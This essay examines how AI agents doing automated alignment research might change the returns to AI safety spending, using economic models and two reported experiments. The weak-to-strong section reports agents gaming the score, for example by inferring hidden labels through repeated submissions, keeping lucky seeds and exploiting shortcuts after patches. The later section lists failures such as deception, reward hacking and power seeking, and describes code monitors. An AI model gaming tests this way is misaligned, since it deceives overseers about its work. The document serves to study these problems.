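# How AI-automated alignment research could change the returns to AI safety spending

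## Why extra safety money buys less, and what AI labour could change

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It is a central part of AI safety, but few people do it. AI companies employ some of these researchers, and philanthropic funders and a few governments pay for many of the rest. The usual view is that this philanthropic and government funding has diminishing returns, largely because there are too few experienced researchers to hire with more money.

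AI systems might change this. An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and iterates on the results with little human help. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since collapsed, made building roughly this kind of system its stated goal in 2023. According to the same article, frontier models can already write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. Research work of this sort is AI labour. A funder pays for it as computing power, which money can buy in bulk, so the returns to safety spending might fall more slowly than they have so far. How much more slowly depends on why they fall.

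### Two reasons the next dollar buys less

The marginal return on safety spending is the extra safety progress that the next dollar buys, while the average return is all the progress so far divided by all the dollars spent so far. The two can differ greatly. If a field's first few million dollars paid for its founding ideas, its average return will stay high for decades, so that average is a poor guide to what a donation today would achieve.

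One reason for the decline is that sensible people take the best projects first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, a post for the Global Priorities Project, worked out what this implies for a field made up of many separate, one-off problems. Suppose the costs of those problems spread over several orders of magnitude while their benefits vary less widely. The cheap and valuable ones go first, and each further step of progress then costs a constant multiple of the step before it. Progress rises with the logarithm of the resources. It follows that a field whose resources grow exponentially will make progress in a straight line, and Cotton-Barratt points to new drug approvals in the United States, which have followed a roughly linear path while the resources behind them grew exponentially. (He adds that the picking of easy fruit may not explain all of that.)

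His made-up medical example illustrates the size of the effect. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending adds 0.6 months. Doubling the whole research budget adds about 14 months. The next doubling adds the same amount but costs twice as much.

The best-known measurements of this decline come from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) defined research productivity as a technology's proportional rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s, while research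 productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity also declined in more than 85% of the individual firms sampled.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers that the spending could have hired. Rising pay for scientists therefore cannot explain the fall in productivity per researcher that they report. Some of the fall may have occurred because later recruits were less able than earlier ones. An AI researcher put to work on the same remaining problems faces the same decline.

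Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, questions why constant *proportional* growth should be the standard for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find. Progress in chips would look better if it were measured by the absolute number of transistors added each year. The problem is more serious for alignment, because researchers have no agreed unit of progress at all. This doesn't undermine the claim that early problems tend to be easier, but any precise claim about how fast returns fall must specify the scale used to measure progress.

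The other reason for the decline is that some research inputs don't grow with the budget. These include experienced researchers, mentors who can train newcomers, and leaders who can run a team or found an organisation. Mentors and leaders take years to develop. When funding grows faster than the supply of these people, it goes into higher salaries, weaker projects, or junior staff who all need attention from the same few senior people. In the extreme case, called a talent bottleneck, more money achieves little because there are too few able researchers to hire.

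AI labour directly eases only this shortage, by adding research capacity. It does not replace the easy problems that have already been solved, although it might have a similar effect indirectly if cheap exploratory work opened up new lines of research. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar possibility for the economy, that new kinds of product keep research productive even as research on each existing kind becomes less so, and found that aggregate research productivity fell too.

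### How large the field is, and how fast its money grows

Funding figures for 2026 suggest that the shortage of people is real. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

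Other funders are growing as well. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest in which many numbers are best guesses, shows Longview Philanthropy growing from $60 million in 2025 to an expected $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and close to $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Governments are smaller funders. In February 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million was available through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs, with first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

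The number of safety researchers has grown much more slowly than funding. Transformer reports an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018 and about 600 by 2025, which is growth of a little under 30% a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in one year and are set to nearly triple in the next. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different years and different sets of organisations, and any headcount depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. But the gap is wide enough that better data would probably not close it.

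Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own impact. This means that people who find and assess grants are scarce too. It also observes that organisations need time to hire and make plans, however much money they have. Its response includes funding higher salaries, so that grantees can compete for talent, and larger budgets for computing power. A higher salary adds a safety researcher if it draws someone from a company's product team, but not if it moves someone between two safety organisations. Spending on computing power avoids this problem, at least where the extra computing can do a person's work.

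### Three effects that look alike

Cheap AI labour could affect the returns to safety spending in three different ways, and people can easily argue for one and then claim another.

- **More progress at every budget.** A given sum buys more research than it used to.
- **A slower fall in the marginal return.** The thousandth million loses less of its value, compared with the first, than it used to.
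- **A bottleneck that moves.** Labour stops being scarce, and some other input, such as people able to judge the results, becomes the thing that money cannot buy quickly.

A collapse in the price of research guarantees only more progress at every budget, and a little algebra shows why. Let B be the budget and p the price of one unit of research labour, so that B/p is the amount of labour the budget buys. This is the same division that Bloom and colleagues made when they divided spending by wages. If Cotton-Barratt's law holds, then

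progress = k·ln(B/p)

where k is a constant that sets the scale. The marginal return is the derivative with respect to B, and it comes out as k/B. The price has vanished. Since ln(B/p) equals ln B − ln p, a cheaper researcher raises progress by a fixed amount and leaves the slope of the curve where it was. A tenfold price cut adds k·ln 10, or about 2.3k, exactly what a tenfold larger budget would have added. In the medical example, where k is about 20 months, that would be nearly four extra years of healthy life. It's an enormous gain. And the next dollar buys precisely what it bought before.

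So in this case, the field is better off when research becomes ten times cheaper, but a donor's next million achieves only as much as it would have before.

She would be right if progress followed a different curve, such as the power law (B/p)^α with α between 0 and 1. The marginal return would then be α·B^(α−1)/p^α, which still depends on the price p, so a tenfold price cut would multiply it by 10^α. That factor is about 3.2 when α = 0.5, which makes progress proportional to the square root of the labour, and about 1.6 when α = 0.2.

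| | Logarithmic, k·ln(B/p) | Square root, (B/p)^0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after a tenfold price cut | rises by 2.3k | rises 3.2 times |
| Marginal return after a tenfold price cut | unchanged | rises 3.2 times |
| Marginal return after a tenfold budget increase | falls to 10% | falls to 32% |

The last row holds at any price of labour. Even under the power law, cheaper labour multiplies the value of every dollar by the same factor, so it doesn't change how fast that value falls as the budget grows. That rate depends on the shape of the curve, which makes a large difference to donors today. If the field's philanthropic funding does grow from $550 million to $1.8 billion in a year, and if that funding were the whole budget, the marginal return would fall by about 70% under the logarithmic curve and about 45% under the square-root curve.

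Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be above his logarithmic curve early in a field's life and below it late. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in nascent ones. Alignment research is young, which favours the square root. But Cotton-Barratt doubts how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, and this is thin evidence on which to base a funding strategy.

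The objection about benchmarks applies here too, because the choice of curve also depends on the units. If progress on one scale equals k·ln(B/p), then the exponential of that progress equals (B/p)^k, so the same progress follows a power law on the new scale. A donor needs the curve for the quantity she cares about, such as the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and counts of papers or first-rate contributors don't measure that.

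### When the price of researchers rises with demand

So far p has been a fixed number, but for human researchers it rises when a field tries to hire more of them quickly. Each researcher then requires more spending on salaries, recruitment and training, and more of mentors' time. Economists call this an upward-sloping supply curve.

In a simple model, the cost of a researcher rises in proportion to the number employed. Doubling the workforce then doubles the cost per researcher and quadruples the total cost, so the workforce grows with the square root of the budget. If progress grows with the square root of the workforce, it grows with the fourth root of the budget. Increasing the budget tenfold then cuts the marginal return to about 18% of its original value, compared with 32% if the cost per researcher were fixed. The return falls both because the problems get harder and because researchers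 get more expensive.

Under the logarithmic curve, the same rising price halves the marginal return at every budget, from k/B to k/(2B), but the return still falls in inverse proportion to the budget. It falls faster than that only if the supply of suitable people tightens as the field grows, so that the hundredth extra hire pushes up costs proportionally more than the tenth did. This seems to describe a field in which senior people train the junior ones. Once nobody suitable is left to hire at any salary, the marginal return falls to zero.

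If a funder can buy AI labour at a fixed price, and we assume for now that a unit of it does the same work as a unit of researcher time, then the price of researchers rises as the field grows only until it matches the price of AI labour. After that, every additional dollar goes to AI labour, and the supply curve is flat. The marginal return still falls because the problems get harder, but no longer because researchers get more expensive. In the square-root example, a tenfold budget again leaves the marginal return at 32% of its original level, rather than 18%.

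This is the best argument that returns would decline more slowly, and it depends more on the unit price of AI labour staying flat as a group buys more than on that price being low. AI labour that cost as much per unit as today's human researchers would still slow the decline if it were immediately available in any quantity. If it cost a hundredth as much but a safety group could use only a strictly capped amount, it would speed up progress until the group reached the cap, and extra money would then buy little again. The price is plausibly flat for safety groups because they use a small share of the world's computing power, but it would not stay flat if many larger buyers were bidding for the same chips.

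### When AI labour needs human judgement

The weak point in that argument is its assumption that a unit of AI labour does the same work as a unit of a researcher's time. Researchers also decide which questions to study, notice when a result looks too good, and judge whether a method is safe to rely on. If AI systems can run the experiments but people still have to make these judgements, more AI labour helps only as far as people can keep up.

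The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It differs from an ordinary elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input. When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, a plentiful input can largely make up for a scarce one, and economists call the two inputs substitutes. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output.

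A standard formula makes the difference visible. Let A be the amount of AI labour, J the amount of human judgement and Y the research output:

Y = [0.5·A^r + 0.5·J^r]^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). In this example, AI labour (A) and judgement (J) both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI labour then rises a hundredfold while judgement stays at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The bracket is 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505, and the output is 1/0.505, or about 1.98, so a hundred times the AI labour does not quite double the research. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. The bracket is 0.5·10 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the output is 5.5², or about 30.

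| AI labour (judgement fixed at 1) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, whatever the budget. The value of one more unit of AI labour falls by a factor of about 2,500 between the first unit and the hundredth, compared with a factor of less than 2 at an elasticity of 2. The formula does not include problems getting harder, so these declines come only from holding judgement fixed while AI labour grows. If judgement had also grown a hundredfold, output would have grown a hundredfold at either elasticity.

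If AI labour and human judgement are complements, adding enough AI labour makes human judgement the bottleneck. With AI labour at 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling human judgement raises output from 1.98 to 3.92, about the same proportional gain as the entire hundredfold increase in AI labour produced. At an elasticity of 2, it would add only about 8%. In the complements case, a funder should therefore buy some AI labour and then return to looking for people, though perhaps of a different sort than before.

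Economists who study how AI speeds up AI research, as opposed to alignment research, describe the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour among the possible bottlenecks. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack "taste", then extra computing power spent on running them becomes less valuable as it outgrows the human workforce. They also warn that AI systems could get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at broader tasks, which would give a funder plenty of A without easing the constraint on J.

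The elasticity is hard to estimate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it between research compute (the computing power used for experiments) and researchers' labour, using data from 2014 to 2024 on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They measured how far the firms shifted from people towards compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift would suggest that one input can easily replace the other. They got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

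Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input differently, as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the inputs perfect complements. The result reversed because raw computing power got much cheaper compared with researchers, while a single experiment near the frontier got more expensive because the models grew so fast. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They had 27 observations and rough wage figures, and they assumed that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

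These estimates can't be applied directly to alignment research, because they compare machines used for experiments with people, while here we are comparing AI labour with human judgement. But their reversal suggests that the result for AI labour could also depend on what is counted. AI labour could look like an excellent substitute for people if we count the hours AI researchers work, and like a poor one if we count confirmed findings. The estimates also point to computing power as an input that could run short. AI researchers need it for their experiments as well as to run, so part of any budget for AI labour has to pay for those experiments.

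Optimists should challenge the formula's assumption that the two inputs keep their roles permanently, because AI systems may take over parts of the judging as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this possibility in a model of AI research in general. The model's tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1, and only humans can do some of them. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing power, but that gain alone is limited by the ceiling in the table. Better technology also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, which raises the ceiling.

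When a safety funder spends money on running agents, it buys more copies of today's AI researchers, and beyond some point those extra copies might be worth very little. AI researchers with better judgement could be worth a great deal. Whether alignment research is closer to the column that stops at 2 or the one that keeps rising is an empirical question, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents did alignment research and people measured the results.

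## Nine AI researchers on one alignment problem

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that nine AI agents had far outscored two human researchers on an open alignment problem, for about $18,000. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and part of the work took place in a fellowship programme at the company. Wen and colleagues wanted to hand well-specified problems to AI systems because researchers are scarce and such problems take time away from the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgment.

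### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the advanced system. The weak model, or teacher, labels examples and gets some of them wrong. The strong model, or student, then trains on those labels. A student that only imitates its teacher will learn the mistakes too. But the student may have capabilities the teacher lacks, and a good training method would bring them out.

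The usual score for it, performance gap recovered (PGR), comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, whose design EleutherAI describes in a study of its own. It needs the accuracy of the teacher, the accuracy of the student, and a ceiling, which is the accuracy that another copy of the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Then

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

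Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25. A student at 79% scores 0.95, and one that falls to 58% scores −0.1. A student can therefore score high without being highly accurate. With these made-up numbers, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would still be wrong on about one example in five.

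Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, partly because each training run then took less than two hours. They prepared three tasks that each required a choice between two options: which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The agents worked mainly on the chat task. For comparison, two of the human researchers spent seven days on the same task, tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

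### How the agents worked

1. Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with ready-made code for training models and for the methods the humans had tuned. The researchers removed all the correct labels from it.
2. Each agent received a short and deliberately vague starting direction. One was to try tools for examining a model's internals, for example, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others.
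3. From there the agent chose its own ideas, designed experiments, trained models and analysed the results, with no prescribed workflow.
4. To find out how good a method was, the agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR. It could do this as often as it liked.
5. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and their code to a shared store, so that each could build on the others' work.

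This is hill-climbing, in which an agent repeatedly changes a method and keeps the changes that raise the score. The best PGR reached 0.97 within five days, after the nine agents had worked a combined 800 hours.

One method the agents found, which scored 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. Say the untrained student gives reply A a 70% probability, the teacher picks reply B, and the teacher is right on 60% of examples of that kind. Bayes' rule puts the probability of A at (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so the method overrules the teacher. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions give a better estimate of where the teacher errs, and the cycle runs a second time. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but had expected some of the successful directions to fail.

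Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without starting directions, and those agents soon crowded into a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, but fell well short of the 0.97 reached by the team with directions. A ninth agent adds very little if all nine try the same thing, so a few vague words from a person greatly increased the return on the same amount of AI labour.

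More guidance than that made agents do worse in development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. This happened when agents had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and when they started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents without a fixed sequence tended to start with a test that needed little compute and run full training only if the test worked.

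People chose the research directions, but they also picked the problem, the models and the score, and built the tests that made the score worth improving. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, understates this contribution in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, when he treats the choice of directions as the only meaningful human role in the research.

### What the $22 an hour covers

The cost was $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or about $22 per hour. Anthropic describes this as the cost of tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) and of training the models in the experiments. It excludes the salaries of the people who built the environment, cleaned the data, tuned the baselines and inspected the results. Since it covers only those 800 hours, it must also exclude the development runs and the second team of nine.

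So $22 is close to the marginal cost of an agent-hour once everything else is in place. The average cost was higher, perhaps much higher. Wen and colleagues say they put substantial effort into making the tests hard to game, but they don't report how many hours it took. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they pay human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of work on the tests would have cost $150,000, more than eight times the agents' bill. The 1,000 hours is a guess for illustration. This cost is also a one-off, and because Wen and colleagues released the environment publicly, the next team to use it can avoid most of the cost.

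Chen and colleagues also report a running cost of about $4 an hour for each agent in their later experiment on ten measurable alignment failures, which covers only the AI model's own work. Their agents used a newer model and a different set-up, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the $22 may have paid for training the small Qwen models rather than for the agents' reasoning. If so, cheaper agents alone would not make this kind of research much cheaper.

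### How agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually the right one, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which is a sensible way to check code but shows nothing about learning from a weak teacher. Other agents trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

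Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but this would not have removed any they missed.

A subtler problem is that unlimited scoring let the agents tune their methods to the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Even in an honest search, the best score from many attempts will partly reflect luck. In the example with a 20-point gap, two lucky points of accuracy add 0.1 to the PGR. That much luck could explain the final rise towards 0.97, but not most of the total rise from 0.23, which is nearly 15 points in the example.

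### Other datasets and a production model

A better check is to test a method on new tasks. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to the maths and coding tasks, where they could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second strong method | not stated | 0.75 | worse than no method |
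| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | not stated | about half of 0.47 |

The 0.94 on maths is the best evidence that the agents had found more than a way to exploit quirks of the chat data, since such a method would not be expected to work on maths. The second method relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, and the student was much worse at judging code than at judging maths.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed. But Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and identify it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. By their account, nobody has reported a production-scale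 test of the 0.97 method.

Wen and colleagues' explanation for the failure fits how the method works. It corrects the teacher only where the student has a clear preference, and on the production data the larger model's preferences were too weak. If the student gives A 50% instead of 70%, the same calculation gives A a probability of 40%, and the teacher's wrong label stands. They suspect that they drew out the model's preferences badly, because they asked for a one-letter answer without letting it reason first. They may be right, and one trial of one method is weak evidence either way. But they also concede that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular data and models the agents started with. Whether the method was badly applied or doesn't transfer matters a lot to a funder, because a better-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters is of little use in itself. The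 $18,000 paid for a candidate method, and finding out whether it works on a model that people use costs more.

### Was the human baseline fair?

The comparison between the agents and the two human researchers was not a fair test of ability. The researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent anything they liked and had the humans' code to start from. The agents also worked for 800 hours, compared with 112 for the humans if each researcher put in seven eight-hour days. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call it a "bounded human comparison", which seems a fair description. *Takes on automating alignment*, a forum post, goes further and suggests that people who ran the same number of experiments could have beaten the agents. It offers no evidence for this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

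To judge returns to spending, though, the two sides should be compared at equal cost rather than equal hours. At $150 an hour, 112 hours of researcher time comes to $16,800 before computing costs, close to what the agents cost, so the two sides were fairly well matched. A funder would be paying for the agents' ability to run many more experiments for the same money, so it makes little sense to correct for that advantage.

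The agents' freedom to invent methods is a more serious problem for the comparison. Two researchers with $18,000, the same freedom and unlimited scoring might have done much better than 0.23, and a researcher who directed a few agents might have done better still. But the gap is large enough that the humans could have done a good deal better and still trailed the agents. Of the five agent-found methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, the weakest scored 0.62. They picked those examples themselves, which makes the agents look somewhat better than they were, but the agents' lead didn't depend on one lucky entry.

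### What the money replaced

On this problem, money did buy research that would otherwise have taken researchers' scarce time. This was possible because people had already supplied most of the judgment when they chose the task and reduced the problem to a score. After that, an extra agent-hour needed almost no extra human attention. AI labour therefore looks like an excellent substitute for researchers *inside* the environment. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether AI labour could have replaced the people who made the environment.

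It also shows how quickly returns can run out on a single problem. At a PGR of 0.97, only 3% of the gap remains, so a second $18,000 spent on the same task would buy very little further progress. To keep getting the same return, a funder would have to keep finding new problems with trustworthy scores. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but this applies only to experiments that don't depend on one another. If a method takes 20 rounds of improvement and each round needs a training run of up to two hours, the work could take 40 hours however many agents a funder pays for.

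Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, meaning tests that agents can improve against without exploiting flaws in them. Anthropic writes more cautiously that evaluation *could* become the bottleneck. It also suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, experienced researchers' sense of which ideas will work. This can only be true where good attempts can be cheaply distinguished from bad ones, so it also depends on good evaluations.

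The experiment's history supports the claim about evaluations. The researchers built three tasks carefully, but only the chat task was resistant enough to gaming for the agents to hill-climb on it. Agents might learn to build the tests too, but Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that a benchmark an agent designed unaided was almost too easy to be useful, and that detailed human direction helped a great deal.

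Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, so the scarce human work in this case came before the agents started rather than after they finished. They don't expect checking to stay this easy, because agents that optimise only for a score may eventually produce methods that people can't follow. One remedy they propose is to train agents to make their work understandable.

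More ambitiously, they hope that weak-to-strong supervision could loosen the bottleneck by itself. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. If a method let a strong model learn reliably from a weaker judge, developers could use people's imperfect judgments to train agents that evaluate fuzzy research well. The method would have to carry over to large models and unfamiliar kinds of work, but the one trial on a production model produced no measurable gain.

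## AI researchers on ten measurable alignment failures

The weak-to-strong experiment covered one problem, so it could not show whether AI agents would do as well on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems. For each one, the agents had to retrain a small language model to remove a known kind of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure. The researchers recorded a score for every attempt, so readers can see how much each further attempt added.

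Chen and colleagues first published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since softened both the title and the abstract, and the results justify both changes. The current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which here means failures that public benchmarks already measure. In the abstract, they added "largely" to the claim that the agents' methods preserved the models' general capability.

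### From literature survey to held-out test

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that clearly showed it and three to five benchmarks that measured it in different ways. They hid one more benchmark from the agents to test whether a fix also worked on material the agents had not tuned it to.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that retraining closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which falls well below the ordinary average when a method neglects one benchmark. With shares of 90%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is only about 42%. If the model doesn't improve at all on the third benchmark, the overall score is zero.

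A run begins with a literature survey, in which four agents search the web for earlier work and write a short recipe for each method they find. Five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel. Each AAR reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few ideas, and writes a short paper about the one it ranks highest. The paper covers the motivation, related work, training method and data, but has no results because the idea hasn't been tested yet. The system then freezes the paper so the agent can't rewrite the rationale to fit the score.

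Before training starts, a monitor (another copy of Claude Opus 4.8) reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor rejects code that differs from what the paper describes. An approved method gets about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI models. The agent then hands the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns the scores and a pass or fail on general capability. The result goes onto a leaderboard that all five agents can read, and the agent starts its next attempt with a fresh session and a file of notes. The run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop rising.

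The agents submit a whole model and never see the test questions, so they can't work out hidden labels the way agents did in the weak-to-strong experiment.

### How much of the gap the agents closed

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | states something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 163 |
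| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 162 |
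| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 221 |

These figures come from the chart that Chen and colleagues published in August. (Its counts add up to 1,660 methods, slightly more than the 1,601 they give elsewhere.) The agents made progress on every failure, but the number of attempts was a poor predictor of how much. They nearly eliminated reward hacking on these benchmarks in 44 attempts, while 221 attempts to reduce sycophancy closed only about a quarter of the gap. A funder who bought the same amount of AI labour for each failure would have got very different amounts of safety.

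On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains remained, although even the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters.

The last test used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst thing the tested model does from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and conversation length. This evidence is stronger than the benchmark scores because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected both the agents and the audits.

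The results depended heavily on having several benchmarks per failure. One team that had only a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method scored −12% and 2% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark made almost no average gain on the tests they hadn't seen. AI labour was of little use here until people had supplied a varied set of benchmarks. They also checked each benchmark by hand, reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

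### Thirty human ideas

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, which the team then implemented and scored on the same benchmarks. The ideas covered seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

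The human researchers, however, never saw a score, so they could not fix a method that worked on three benchmarks but failed on the fourth. Such a method scores zero overall because the benchmark scores are combined with a geometric mean. On three of the seven alignment failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, though one round of feedback might have improved some of them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have proposed stronger ideas.

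The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods per failure, while people offered about four ideas per failure. If both sets of scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 4 would average about one standard deviation above the mean and the best of 150 about 2.6, so the agents would win comfortably without having better ideas. This advantage is worth paying for to the extent that the spread in scores reflects real differences between methods, rather than noise in the scoring, which would exaggerate the agents' lead.

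For deception, for example, the agents' advantage depends heavily on whether averages or best methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, which would mean that a single untested human idea closed more than 60% of the gap. The two best methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

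The agents' advantage seems to have come from iterating rather than from better starting points. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where vague directions from people greatly improved the agents' results. A likely explanation is that these ten failures already have large literatures, and every team began by reading them, so human ideas reached all the agents. Chen and colleagues' test compares runs in which a person sets the first direction with runs in which the agent does. As they note, it does not measure whether human ideas help.

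### What a run costs

Chen and colleagues report that inference (running the AI model) costs $4 an hour per agent. At that rate, five agents cost at most $960 per failure over 48 hours, or about $6 for each of 150 methods. A human researcher at $150 an hour costs up to $1,200 for one idea. The agents typically overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, at a cost of about $130 if that figure is elapsed time for the whole team.

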